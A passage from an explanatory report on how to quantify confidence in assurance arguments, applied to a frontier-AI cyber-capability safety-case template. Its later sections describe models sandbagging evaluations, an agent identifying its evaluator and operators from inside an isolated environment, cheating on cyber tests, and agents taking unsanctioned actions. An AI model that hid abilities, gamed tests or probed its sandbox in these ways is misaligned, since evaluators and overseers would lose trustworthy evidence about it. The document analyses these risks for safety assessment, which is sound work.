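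Both rules give only lower bounds, so these low figures don't show that a system is unsafe. If the 50 claims were always true or false together, the probability that all of them are true would be 99%, not 50% or 60.5%.

The product rule also ignores the shape of the argument. Fifty claims give 60.5% whether they all support one parent or form ten groups of five. Adding a second argument for the same claim even lowers the result. If testing gives 95% confidence that software has no unreachable code and static analysis gives 90%, the product is 85.5%, less than either method gives alone. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* suggested that diverse arguments for a single claim should give more confidence than this. In their December 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby give a way to calculate how much more, and they no longer recommend the two older rules for general use.

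### Diverse subclaims

In the new method, the formula depends on why the author split the claim. A concern is a possible scenario in which the parent claim is false. The calculation starts as if the parent had no support, and each subclaim then eliminates some of the concerns. Confidence in the parent is the total probability of the eliminated concerns, so it depends on how much the subclaims overlap in the concerns they eliminate.

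Testing and static analysis are diverse because they look for faults in different ways. Let a be the share of concerns that testing eliminates and b the share that static analysis eliminates. Adding a and b counts the overlap twice, so the assessor has to subtract it once. If the two methods are independent, static analysis eliminates the same share of testing's concerns as it does of all concerns, and the overlap is a × b:

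conf(parent) = a + b − ab = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

Doubt in the parent claim is the product of the individual doubts. Confidences of 95% and 90% leave doubts of 5% and 10%, whose product is 0.5%, so confidence in the parent is 99.5%.

The step still logically requires both subclaims. Bloomfield and Rushby reject the idea that a reviewer who dislikes one of the arguments can rely on the other.

Independence matters most when confidence is low. Two subclaims at 49% each give 74% by this formula, but the true figure could be as low as 49% if they eliminate the same concerns, or as high as 98% if they eliminate entirely different ones. When assessors can't justify independence, they can use the higher of the two confidences, which is safe even if one subclaim adds nothing to the other.

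There is another problem, which independence doesn't solve. Suppose an assessor was already 80% sure that the software had no unreachable code, which is odds of 4 to 1. The tests alone would raise this to 95% (19 to 1), and static analysis alone would raise it to 90% (9 to 1). The likelihood ratios are therefore 19/4 and 9/4. If the two methods make their mistakes independently, the odds after both are

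4 × 19/4 × 9/4 ≈ 43 to 1

or 97.7%. The remaining doubt is 2.3%, more than four times what the formula gives, because multiplying the doubts counts the assessor's initial confidence twice. An assessor who started at 50% would reach 99.4%, so the formula works well for people who had no strong opinion to begin with.

### Partitioned subclaims

When an author splits a claim over hazards, components or operating conditions, each subclaim deals with its own part of the concerns. The assessor gives each part a weight for its share of the total risk and takes the weighted average:

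conf(parent) = w1c1 + w2c2 + … + wncn

Bloomfield and Rushby's example has two hazards. Hazard 1 alone carries 60% of the risk, hazard 2 alone carries 30%, and all other cases carry 10%. With confidences of 90%, 95% and 80%, the result is

0.6 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 90.5%

Suppose the parent claim is that the system controls every hazard. That is true only if the system controls the "other cases", and the assessor is only 80% confident that it does. The probability that the parent claim is true therefore cannot exceed 80%, and if the three subclaims are independent, it is 68.4%.

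The weighted average estimates how likely the system is to cope with the next hazardous situation. Bloomfield and Rushby justify their formula by the law of total probability, which requires exactly one of the three cases to apply. That is reasonable for a single occasion, but a pump used in a hospital for several years will probably encounter all three. A manager who wants to know whether the pump controls every hazard needs the product or the sum of doubts instead.

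### Cumulative subclaims

Some subclaims build on each other. Suppose the pump must stop when air enters the line. The assessors are 90% confident that the sensor detects the air, 89% confident that the motor stops if the sensor has detected it, and 95% confident that a valve closes if both of those have happened. All three must work, so the assessors multiply:

0.90 × 0.89 × 0.95 ≈ 76.1%

This product is exact because each figure already takes the earlier successes into account. If the assessors had judged the motor and the valve without that information, they might have given 85% and 80%. The product would be only 61.2%, because it would ignore that one success makes the next more likely. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the cumulative form with a procedure for taking a dangerous AI function out of service, an example from *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*.

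### The same figures under different formulas

Bloomfield and Rushby compare the formulas for three subclaims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8:

| Formula | Assumption about the subclaims | Confidence in the parent |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | None | 0.55 |
| Product | They are independent, and all must be true | 0.612 |
| Chain of conditional probabilities | Each builds on the one before | 0.761 |
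| Simple average | They cover separate parts of equal weight | 0.85 |
| Weighted average | They cover separate parts with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.865 |
| Highest confidence | The strongest covers everything the others do | 0.9 |
| Product of doubts | They are diverse and independent | 0.997 |

The chain uses the conditional figures from the air-sensor example. The printed weighted average of 0.865 is right for the weights above, but the printed formula swaps two of the confidences and would give 0.86.

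Doubt about the parent claim ranges from 45% to 0.3%, a factor of 150, although the assessors' confidence in the individual subclaims is the same in nearly every row. A reviewer should therefore spend more time on the choice of formula than on whether a subclaim deserves 85% or 87%. An author under pressure could improve a disappointing result by describing the subclaims as diverse. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend trying several formulas when nobody knows how the subclaims are related, and looking more closely if the answer changes much. For complicated dependencies, they suggest a Bayesian network like the one for the test oracle. Someone has to design that network for the particular step, because the argument tree doesn't contain the dependencies.

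### What a sideclaim does to the total

So far the calculations have ignored the sideclaim. Bloomfield and Rushby multiply by confidence in it at each step:

conf(parent) = k × (combined confidence in the subclaims) × conf(sideclaim)

The factor k allows for any remaining uncertainty about the inference, and is normally 1. If a step has one subclaim at 80%, a sideclaim at 90% and a k of 0.95, confidence in the parent claim is 68.4%.

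In the unreachable-code example, the sideclaim is that testing and static analysis are diverse and independent enough. If the assessors are 90% confident of this, the total falls from 99.5% to about 89.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that diversity adds little when confidence in the sideclaim is low, but here the total is lower than the 95% from testing alone. Taken literally, this means that adding static analysis reduced the engineers' confidence in their software.

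The explanation is that the formula leaves something out. Writing S for the sideclaim, the full probability of the parent is

P(parent) = P(parent | S) × P(S) + P(parent | not S) × P(not S)

The method keeps the first term and treats the second as zero, as if the parent were certain to be false whenever the sideclaim is. But the parent may still be true when the sideclaim is false. If testing and static analysis turn out to overlap completely, the assessors still have the 95% from testing. The full calculation is then

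0.995 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 ≈ 99.1%

so the simple product is almost ten percentage points too low.

For a sideclaim about completeness, the second term is usually much smaller. If the hazard list is incomplete, the pump can control every hazard only if its defences happen to work against one that nobody considered. Treating that chance as zero is a reasonable precaution. An assessor can include the second term if they know what would follow from a false sideclaim, or otherwise leave it out and present the result as a lower bound. The result is a lower bound only if the first term isn't too high, which it would be if a weighted average were used for "every hazard".

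Because the other factors can't exceed 1, the calculated confidence can't exceed confidence in the sideclaim. If the assessors are 90% confident that the hazard list is complete, even perfect evidence about every listed hazard can't raise the result above 90%. The effect also compounds over a chain of steps. With ten steps of one subclaim each, 99% confidence in each sideclaim limits confidence in the top claim to 90.4%, even if the evidence at the bottom is certain. The new method therefore only partly avoids the problem that made the product rule unhelpful.

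### Putting a number on residual doubt

Bloomfield and Rushby offer two options for doubts that the engineers have accepted. Assessors can leave these doubts out of the calculation, on the grounds that the engineers have already shown the risks are negligible, or they can estimate their confidence that each doubt will have no impact and carry this figure up the tree like any other.

Under the second option, confidence falls as similar doubts accumulate, as with the dismissed warnings from static analysis. But one probability can't express severity as well. A 1% doubt about a false alarm and a 1% doubt about a fatal overdose lower confidence by the same amount. Bloomfield and Rushby also give a formula that estimates overall risk by asking how bad things would be if the argument were wrong:

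R = Pok × Rok + (1 − Pok) × Rnot ok

Here Pok is confidence in the argument, Rok is the risk if the argument is right, and Rnot ok is the risk if it is wrong.

Suppose the argument concludes that the pump's chance of a fatal failure is at most one in ten million per use, and the assessors are 99% confident in that conclusion. If they know nothing about the chance of failure when the conclusion is wrong, they have to allow for the pump being certain to fail fatally in that case. The overall chance they must allow for is then about one in a hundred per use, and almost all of it comes from doubt about the argument. Lowering the claimed figure to one in a hundred million would hardly change it.

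In workshop slides, Strigini (2025) recommends "backup claims" for this situation, which are weaker claims that would still hold if the main one were wrong. In the pump's case, the assessors might be 99.99% confident that the chance of a fatal failure is no worse than one in ten thousand. They then have to assume the worst case for only the remaining 0.01%, and the overall chance of a fatal failure falls to about one in ten thousand, a hundredfold improvement. Regulators like to see backup claims even though they would be superfluous if the main claim were certain, and Strigini thinks the regulators are right.

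### Keeping disbelief separate from uncertainty

In the formulas above, 70% confidence in a claim means 30% doubt, whether the doubt comes from evidence against the claim or from a lack of evidence. Dempster-Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence developed in the 1960s and 1970s, represents these separately. An assessor might assign 0.7 to "the claim is true", 0.1 to "the claim is false" and 0.2 to "it could be either". Belief in the claim is then 0.7, and its plausibility, which is 1 minus belief in its negation, is 0.9.

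Dempster's rule combines two independent sources. In an example that Graydon and Holloway take from Ayoub and colleagues, a fault tree analysis has the values above, and test results have 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The sources contradict each other with weight 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.19, which the rule discards. It then divides what is left by 0.81. The combinations that support the claim add up to

(0.7 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5) / 0.81 ≈ 0.815

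For comparison, multiplying the doubts of 30% and 50% would give a confidence of 0.85.

Bloomfield and Rushby think such methods are plausible for weighing evidence but unsuitable for the rest of an argument. They would deal with evidence against a claim earlier, as a defeater, and they take the many competing combination rules as a sign that nobody has settled the details. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* still uses the idea, building on a related theory that also separates belief, disbelief and uncertainty. In *Certus* (2025), assessors instead describe confidence with fuzzy sets (vague categories with numerical boundaries) and write the rule for each step themselves. This avoids a single formula for every argument but gives the author more to justify.

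### Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples

Graydon and Holloway examined 12 methods for quantifying confidence. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or a related approach, and one used weighted averages. For each method, they tried to reproduce the inventors' own example, then changed it to see whether the answer remained believable.

Graydon and Holloway found implausible results for nine of the 12 techniques. Bloomfield and Rushby slightly overstate this finding by applying it to all 12. Two of the other three had no worked example that Graydon and Holloway could replicate, and the third had one that they found unsuitable as a starting point.

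In one counterexample, strong evidence about some hazards hides a lack of evidence about another. The system has 21 hazards, and the proof that engineers eliminated the twentieth is worthless because someone entered the wrong premises into the theorem prover. Under Ayoub and colleagues' method, this lowers support for the top claim only from 0.801 to 0.765, and the argument still counts as acceptable.

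Graydon and Holloway then relabel the first 19 hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence. They report that support falls to 0.079. They seem to have divided by 21 when only three hazards were left, since an equally weighted average of the three is 0.555. Their objection still holds, because relabeling hazards shouldn't change the result, but the effect is much smaller than the published figure suggests.

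Cyra and Górski's rule for hazards has the opposite flaw. It works like multiplication, so small doubts compound quickly. An assessor who has high confidence or better that each of 20 hazards is controlled ends up with "very low" confidence that the system is safe.

A third counterexample concerns completeness. In a method by Zhao and colleagues, the top claim is that a system is safe because engineers have eliminated hazards A and B. Graydon and Holloway varied confidence that the hazard list was complete. The last column below shows what happens if that confidence is instead a sideclaim that multiplies the 90% confidence in the subclaims:

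| Confidence that the list is complete | Zhao and colleagues' result | Result with a sideclaim |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90.0% | 89.9% |
| 85% | 89.5% | 76.5% |
| 0.1% | 86.4% | 0.09% |

Nobody who completely distrusted the hazard analysis should be 86% confident that the system is safe. Here the sideclaim is clearly an improvement.

### The reply, and what it leaves open

Bloomfield and Rushby reply mainly that, in Assurance 2.0, reviewers check the logic before anyone calculates confidence. Reviewers would not accept a claim as true if its evidence were worthless, so they would stop and repair the argument. This deals with the extreme cases, such as the faulty proof or a hazard list with 0.1% confidence.

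The case for averaging is less convincing when a weakness is moderate. Suppose reviewers accept 20 equally weighted claims, each stating that the system controls a particular hazard, with 99% confidence in 19 of them and 90% in the other. The average is 98.6%, although the probability that the system controls all 20 hazards cannot be more than 90%. Bloomfield and Rushby say that numerical assessment can reveal such weak subclaims, but an assessor has to look at the separate figures to find them. They still recommend the product and the sum of doubts as supplementary warnings, and this example is a good reason to calculate both.

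They also consider the objection about relabelling. Two subclaims at 95% and 50% have an average of 72.5%, but dividing the first into ten subclaims at 95% raises it to 90.9%. They call this contrived and argue that the smaller parts would have lower confidence, as ten small test campaigns would each give less confidence than one large one. This is true when a subclaim is divided by evidence, but not when it is divided by hazard. If the assessors are 95% confident that the pump prevents all overdoses, they must be at least 95% confident that it prevents overdoses caused by software. The better answer is to make the ten new subclaims share the original weight of one half, which keeps the result at 72.5%.

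Beyond the arithmetic, Graydon and Holloway object that they know of no trustworthy source for the figures assessors must supply, and that few of the 12 methods include a rule for deciding how much confidence is enough to put a system into service. Bloomfield and Rushby's formulas provide neither a source nor a rule, and weights give assessors another set of numbers to estimate.

Evidence that the results are accurate is also scarce. Graydon and Holloway found one experiment, in which Cyra and Górski asked 31 Master's students to assess simple arguments on a scale of verbal categories. The method's answers differed from the students' by about one category, and the students' own answers changed by nearly as much when they repeated an assessment. But Cyra and Górski had used the same data to set up the method, and the students' answers may have been wrong. In a survey about another method,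 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, but this is only evidence of what they expected.

Graydon and Holloway propose more demanding tests:

- whether different assessors get similar results from the same argument;
- whether different acceptable arguments for the same system give similar results;
- whether systems with higher calculated confidence have fewer accidents.

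Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 report relies on worked examples and includes none of these tests. The third would be especially difficult because accidents are rare and safety cases are usually confidential.

### Whether practitioners want the numbers

Few of the practitioners Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed showed much enthusiasm for quantitative methods, and some doubted that the results would be trustworthy. Bloomfield and Rushby hope that simpler calculations, used alongside reviews, will ease these concerns. Simpler calculations should help reviewers see where a result came from, but they don't improve the experts' estimates.

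Expressing confidence in words can also mislead. Before the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, officials understood an assessment of a "fair chance" of success in different ways. Bloomfield and Rushby use the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 to illustrate the danger of relying on numbers. Engineers were seriously worried about how the seals on the booster rockets would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the uncertainty.

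In a March 2026 revision, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend their method only as an addition to the main tests, which are logical soundness and the search for defeaters. They find it useful for comparing arguments and for deciding how much assurance work a less critical system needs. These uses depend less on the exact figures, because an assessor can change one estimate and see how much the total changes.

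Even this can mislead engineers about what to improve. Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2026), in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, warn that a tree does not show how a single factor can undermine confidence in several branches. Suppose the pump's tests and its static analysis both rely on the same incorrect requirements document. Engineers might conclude from the calculation that they need more testing or a better analyser, since each would raise confidence in its own branch, when the most important doubt is about the requirements document.

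## A published AI safety argument, step by step

Later events can test an argument about real AI models, unlike the safety case for the imaginary drug pump. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out a case for releasing a model on the grounds that it lacks the ability to help with serious cyberattacks. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and at what is now the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Their model is hypothetical, and developers have to fill in their own test results, but the template spells out reasoning that developers were already relying on when they tested a model and then released it.

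This is an inability argument, which relies on the system being unable to cause the harm even without safeguards. A control argument relies instead on safeguards to prevent the harm, and a trustworthiness argument relies on the system consistently behaving well even though it could cause the harm. Goemans and colleagues chose inability because it is the simplest and best understood.

### From the top claim to a test score

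The top claim is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues let others decide what is unacceptable. They avoid a numerical threshold because nobody can yet measure such risks reliably, and a number would suggest more rigour than the method has.

The argument has separate branches for conventional and novel cyberattacks, and only the conventional branch is really an inability argument. Nobody can write a test for an attack that nobody has thought of, so the branch on novel attacks relies on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency procedure for taking the model offline.

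That branch consists of risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, the attacker is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst with $1,000 and a few weeks to spare. This person wants to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The claim is that the model cannot raise them to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", who has one to three years of professional experience.

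Nobody can test this on a working power station, so the testers use proxy tasks called capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. One set of exercises covers finding vulnerabilities and another covers exploiting them. The evidence at the bottom of the tree is a result, such as the model scoring no higher than an apprentice would.

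Each move up the tree needs a sideclaim:

| Step | Sideclaim it needs | How the template treats it |
|---|---|---|
| From two kinds of attack to all cyber risk | Every dangerous attack is either conventional or novel | Stated, and assumed without evidence |
| From risk models to all conventional attacks | The list of risk models is complete | Stated as a need to justify the selection, with outside review as support |
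| From proxy tasks to a risk model | A model that fails the tasks could not help with the real attack | Stated and argued for, on the unsupported assumption that the argument covers every relevant aspect of the tasks |
| From ways of testing to the proxy tasks | The ways of testing cover how attackers would use the model | Stated, with expert opinion as support |
| From a low score to a lack of ability | Testers drew out the model's full ability | Stated and argued for, on the unsupported assumption that weak testing and deliberate underperformance are the only key causes of a misleading score |
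| The same step | The model did not underperform on purpose | Stated as a subclaim, with further training of the model as evidence |
| From the test to real use | Test conditions match those after release | Divided among several of the claims above |

This is a better record than most safety cases have, because a reader can see which conditions have no support. Goemans and colleagues also acknowledge that completeness is "perhaps the core challenge" for safety cases of this kind.

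### Attacks that belong to neither branch

The paper leaves the split into conventional and novel attacks as an assumption, on the grounds that the two are opposites and so cover every attack. But its definitions are not opposites. A conventional attack uses techniques that are "well-understood and currently observed", while a novel attack uses currently unknown methods. If a researcher publishes a new technique that no criminal has used yet, an attack using it would not be conventional, because the technique is not currently observed, and would not be novel, because the method is known.

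Defining "novel" as "not conventional" would close this gap. The monitoring branch would then have to cover the published technique, although testers could have tried it on the model before release.

A larger gap comes from the definition of "uplift". The claim in the conventional branch is that the model gives attackers no uplift. The template defines uplift as raising an attacker to a higher tier of skill, and its seven tiers run from a novice to a well-resourced nation state. A model that let an apprentice carry out a hundred times as many apprentice-level attacks would therefore give no uplift. No model could uplift the best-resourced states either, because there is no tier above them.

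The branch also assumes a human attacker. Goemans and colleagues left autonomous attacks by AI systems and the scale of attacks to further research. The argument lacks a sideclaim that uplift to a higher tier is the only way a model could make conventional attacks unacceptably dangerous. That claim has become harder to defend since July 2026, when agents under test took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

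### Testing only the easiest attacks

Combining seven tiers of attacker with the three methods the template mentions and three kinds of target would already give 63 risk models. Goemans and colleagues ask developers to evaluate at least the "easiest" ones, which need the least sophisticated abilities. If the AI model can't help with these, they consider it unlikely to help with anything worse.

That inference needs its own sideclaim, that attacks which are easy for people are also easy for models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' cyber abilities, gives some reason to doubt this. Irregular gave models tasks on real, current software and hardware with no planted vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, succeeded on 14% of the easy tasks and 15% of the medium ones. Such a small difference could be chance, but if the sideclaim were true, we would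 expect the model to do clearly better on the easy tasks.

The template also lists a defeater for the choice of risk models: governments may keep some attack methods secret. It suggests working with national cybersecurity authorities, which should help with secret methods. For ordinary omissions, the London clinics suggest that a reviewer should write a separate list before reading the developer's.

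### From practice tasks to real attacks

The proxy tasks are adequate if a model that fails them would be no help with the real attack. Goemans and colleagues would support this with expert opinion and with experiments that measure how people at each tier perform. They add two defeaters. Evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks the model does badly, and combined scores may miss abilities that matter when someone uses several skills together.

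The claim and the evidence also use slightly different thresholds. The claim rules out raising a non-expert to the level of an apprentice "or above", but the evidence is that the model did not score higher than an apprentice. A model that scored exactly as well as an apprentice would be consistent with the evidence but contradict the claim. The developer can fix this by requiring a score lower than an apprentice's.

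The baseline is harder to fix. The template's definitions assume that a non-expert already has access to commercial AI models, but in its example of how to measure what people can do unaided, participants use only internet search. The difference between these baselines may have been small in 2024, but it now greatly affects what counts as uplift.

### Drawing out the model's full ability

A model may do badly on a test because the testers used it badly. How hard they need to try depends on the attacker in the risk model. At the most demanding level, they should improve the prompts, give the model tools such as a web browser, and train it further on examples of the task (fine-tuning), until more effort brings little improvement. Even then, a nation state might get more out of the model by training it on a private collection of vulnerabilities. Goemans and colleagues suggest allowing for this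 by setting cautious thresholds.

A model may also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought current models were very unlikely to be capable of it. Their main evidence against it would come from fine-tuning, since training on correct examples should make it hard for a model to keep hiding an ability. But the examples may be poor, or the model may not apply what it learned to new tasks.

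The paper also treats sandbagging as less relevant to a case that deals only with misuse. That seems mistaken, because the case rests on a test score, and a model that hid an ability from testers might still use it to help a criminal.

A low score could also be due to chance. The template's discussion of weak testing is about better prompts, tools and training, and a team could do all of that well and still run each test only once, although someone could count too few attempts as weak testing too.

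In its tests, AISI gives models open internet access and switches off some safety filters, which suits a claim about what a model can do without safeguards. Other differences from real use matter less than they seem to. For example, a practice network without defenders is easier to attack than a real one, so a model that fails there would probably fail against a defended network too. If the model succeeds, however, the result is much weaker evidence of how it would do against a defended network.

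### How likely is a pass if the claim is false?

The value of a pass depends on how often a capable model would also pass. Some of the best evidence on this comes from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026. AISI tested this Anthropic model on a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a person about 20 hours. The model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. About a month later, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 2 of 10, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

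Suppose a tester treats a model as safe if it never finishes the attack. If these success rates are accurate and the attempts are independent, the chance of passing a model that can finish it is:

| Attempts | Success rate of 30% | Success rate of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 80% |
| 5 | 17% | 33% |
| 10 | 3% | 11% |

A tester would learn more by counting completed steps, because Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 on average. But with one attempt and a simple pass mark, a capable model would usually pass without hiding anything.

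A test with too small a computing budget could also miss what the non-expert would find. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. AISI has also run many of its shorter tasks with a limit of 2.5 million. If tokens cost $10 per million, the non-expert's $1,000 would buy 100 million, forty times the lower limit.

The probability of sandbagging is harder to estimate. A model that underperforms only in tests has to recognise when it is being tested, which seems quite possible. In April 2026, AISI reported that an open-source agent, OpenClaw, had identified the institute by name from inside an isolated environment, despite AISI's initial countermeasures. The agent also inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. But a model that recognises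 its tester may not decide to underperform, and this result does not give a rate for either.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* reports a 19% estimate from a panel of language models for the chance that a model schemes and defeats fine-tuning. This was the panel's only low estimate for the template's eight defeaters. The figure is an opinion generated by a small 2024 model, so it shouldn't carry much weight.

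AISI also reported in a July 2026 post that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. For an inability argument, cheating is usually the safer kind of error because it makes the model look more capable. It becomes dangerous if testers count every run with cheating as a failure and so overlook a model that could have succeeded without cheating.

Some invented figures show how these causes combine. Suppose that a capable model has a 20% chance of passing because of weak testing, a separate 10% chance because the tasks miss its ability, and some further chance *s* of passing because it sandbags. If these are independent, then

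P(pass | claim false) = 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 × (1 − *s*)

Suppose also that a model without the ability passes 95% of the time:

| Chance of sandbagging | P(pass given claim false) | Likelihood ratio | Confidence after a pass, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 28% | 3.4 | 77% |
| 5% | 32% | 3.0 | 75% |
| 30% | 50% | 1.9 | 66% |

Even if models never sandbag, a pass is fairly weak evidence here, so developers have good reason to improve ordinary testing first. But while repeating a test reduces the effect of chance, it may not help if the model recognises the test and underperforms every time.

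### Applying Assurance 2.0 to the template

The template has defeaters and sideclaims but gives no measure of confidence. Barrett and colleagues tried to add one in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. They followed the stages of Assurance 2.0, first making a positive case, then searching for defeaters and finally assessing residual doubt. They want the search to include challengers from inside and outside the company who are biased against the system, as a prosecutor is against a defendant, to offset the developers' bias in its favour.

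Barrett and colleagues worked out part of the branch on novel attacks in detail, using hypothetical evidence. The parent claim is that the developer can detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. It has three subclaims:

- monitoring detects every novel attack within one day;
- staff revise the safety case within five days of detecting one;
- the company takes the model offline within one day of the top claim becoming false.

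As with the vehicle that had to detect an obstacle and then brake, the sideclaim rules out delays between these activities.

As the last subclaim is worded, if an attack makes the top claim false on Monday and monitoring detects it on Tuesday, the company has to shut the model down that same day, before anyone has revised the safety case. Barrett and colleagues presumably meant within a day of *finding* the claim false. They also report trouble interpreting some of the template's wording, and suggest standard terms for such claims.

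This branch of the argument has two defeaters. The first is that some past attacks went undetected for many weeks, which counts against the monitoring claim. The second is that managers may ignore the shutdown procedure when under pressure to keep the model running, so a successful drill may not represent a real emergency. Until someone resolves the doubt about managers, the shutdown subclaim is unsupported, and so are the seven-day claim, the claim about novel attacks and the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Perfect results on every capture-the-flag exercise would not change that, because those results support a different branch.

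### The seven-day shutdown in numbers

To show how confidence spreads upwards, Barrett and colleagues chose figures for the evidence and for each subclaim's own sideclaim:

| Subclaim | Evidence | Sideclaim | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| Revision | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Removal | 80% | 70% | 56% |

Multiplying the last column gives 21.8%. The doubts of 52%, 19% and 44% add up to 115%, so the sum-of-doubts method gives a confidence of 0. Barrett and colleagues publish slightly lower totals for the product method, about 20% in one place and 17% in another, because they also count the sideclaim about delays. With 80% confidence in that sideclaim, 21.8% falls to 17.4%.

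In their December 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby returned to this example with their newer formulas. They treat the subclaims as cumulative because staff can revise the case only after detecting an attack, and the company removes the model only after that. They argue that each figure is already conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, so the product of 21.8%, which had previously seemed an approximation, is exact.

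This probably goes too far. "Staff revise the case within five days *of detecting an attack*" is a conditional claim, but 81% is a conditional probability only if the assessors assumed the detection claim was true when they gave that figure. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the same budget and team might affect all three activities. An assessor who learned that monitoring catches every attack within a day would therefore have reason to think better of the whole organisation. If she then raised her probabilities to 90% for revision and 75% for removal, the result would be 32.4%.

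The calculation is more useful for comparing designs. If the company took the model offline as soon as it detected an attack and revised the safety case afterwards, the claim would depend only on detection and removal. The time limit would fall from seven days to two, and confidence would rise to 0.48 × 0.56, or about 27%, if removal were just as reliable in the new order. This design would also cause more shutdowns for false alarms, which managers might resist.

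### Doubts that come from outside

Barrett and colleagues take three categories of residual doubt from Bloomfield and Rushby and add a fourth, contextual doubt:

| Category | What it concerns | Example for the template |
|---|---|---|
| Deductiveness | Whether the premises are enough for the conclusion | Low scores may have another cause besides weak testing and sandbagging |
| Evidential | Whether the evidence is good enough | Records of past attacks may leave out those that nobody detected |
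| Interior | Whether a valid step suits the actual setting | Staff may wait for approval between steps that should follow at once |
| Contextual | Conditions beyond the developer's control | Criminals may build better tools for using the model |

Contextual doubts overlap with assumptions about the environment, such as which tubing a hospital buys for the pump. The new category is still useful because these doubts can grow even when the model, the evidence and the argument stay the same. Barrett and colleagues suggest managing these doubts by monitoring the safety case after release.

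Barrett and colleagues could not resolve a difficulty with monitoring. The template relies on monitoring because nobody can foresee novel attacks. If some doubt remains about the monitoring, Assurance 2.0 requires someone to assess the risk of accepting that doubt, which means estimating how likely and how severe the unforeseen attacks would be. Barrett and colleagues suggest arguing instead that the people and systems under attack are resilient enough to withstand the attacks, but that depends on the outside world, and a developer can do little to make it true.

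### Which defeater to investigate first

The order in which a team investigates defeaters affects how much work it wastes. Barrett and colleagues would start with defeaters that threaten the logic of the argument, then take those that might force large changes. They rank the rest by a score. With equal weights, it is

(probability that the defeater is sustained + gain in confidence if it is refuted) / effort

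The defeater about undetected attacks has a probability of 0.75, a gain of 0.08 and an effort of 0.6. The one about managers has 0.65, 0.03 and 0.8:

(0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6 ≈ 1.38

(0.65 + 0.03) / 0.8 = 0.85

The team should therefore investigate undetected attacks first, which seems sensible. However, the formula can also give high priority to a defeater that makes no difference. A defeater that is certain to be sustained but has no effect on confidence, with an effort of 0.6, would score 1.67 and rank above both. Barrett and colleagues notice that probability far outweighs the gain in their example, and recommend trying different weights. Multiplying the probability by the damage that a sustained defeater would do might work better, since a harmless defeater would then score zero.

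### What proved unworkable

The overall percentage was the main disappointment. Confidence in the seven-day claim depends on seven figures: three for evidence, three for the sideclaims beneath the subclaims, and one for the sideclaim about delays. If the figures are equal, each must be about 99.3% to reach 95% confidence in the claim, whether the figures are multiplied or the doubts are added. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify such figures for how managers will behave in an emergency. The seven-day claim is also a small part of one branch of the argument, and 95% may be too low for a catastrophic risk.

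Like Bloomfield and Rushby, they conclude that the percentages are useful for comparisons but not as an absolute measure of safety. The newer formulas don't help with the seven-day shutdown, because every part of it has to work.

Assurance 2.0 also lacked a threshold for overall confidence and a procedure for assessing residual risks. The paper's sample summary for executives shows quantified confidence as low, and the paper accepts that this could justifiably raise questions. It still recommends the method for the scrutiny it forces on developers, and reports no obvious way to shorten the work.

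### The results of 2026

Since 2024, the inability claim has become untenable for the strongest models. AISI found that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Digital Watch reports that in a later comparison, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%. The two figures for Mythos Preview may differ because AISI changed its tasks, but both indicate ability far above the apprentice level at which the template sets its threshold.

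The change was faster than AISI had expected. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber task models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did significantly better than the faster trend predicted.

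In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model with "Critical" cyber capability, the level above "High". In external tests by Irregular, Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy tasks on real software and hardware, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI could therefore hardly base its safety argument on Astra being unable to help attackers.

The template's worked example uses the claim that a model cannot help a non-expert attack critical infrastructure. For Mythos Preview, that claim is now unsupported because the model exceeds the proxy thresholds, but AISI's tests don't prove it false. The simulated company network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI cannot say whether it could attack a well-defended system. The model also failed to complete a simulated attack on industrial equipment, but it got stuck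 in the ordinary office systems, so the result is weak evidence about its ability to attack the equipment itself. The corresponding claim about small, weakly defended companies is almost certainly false.

### What remains of the argument

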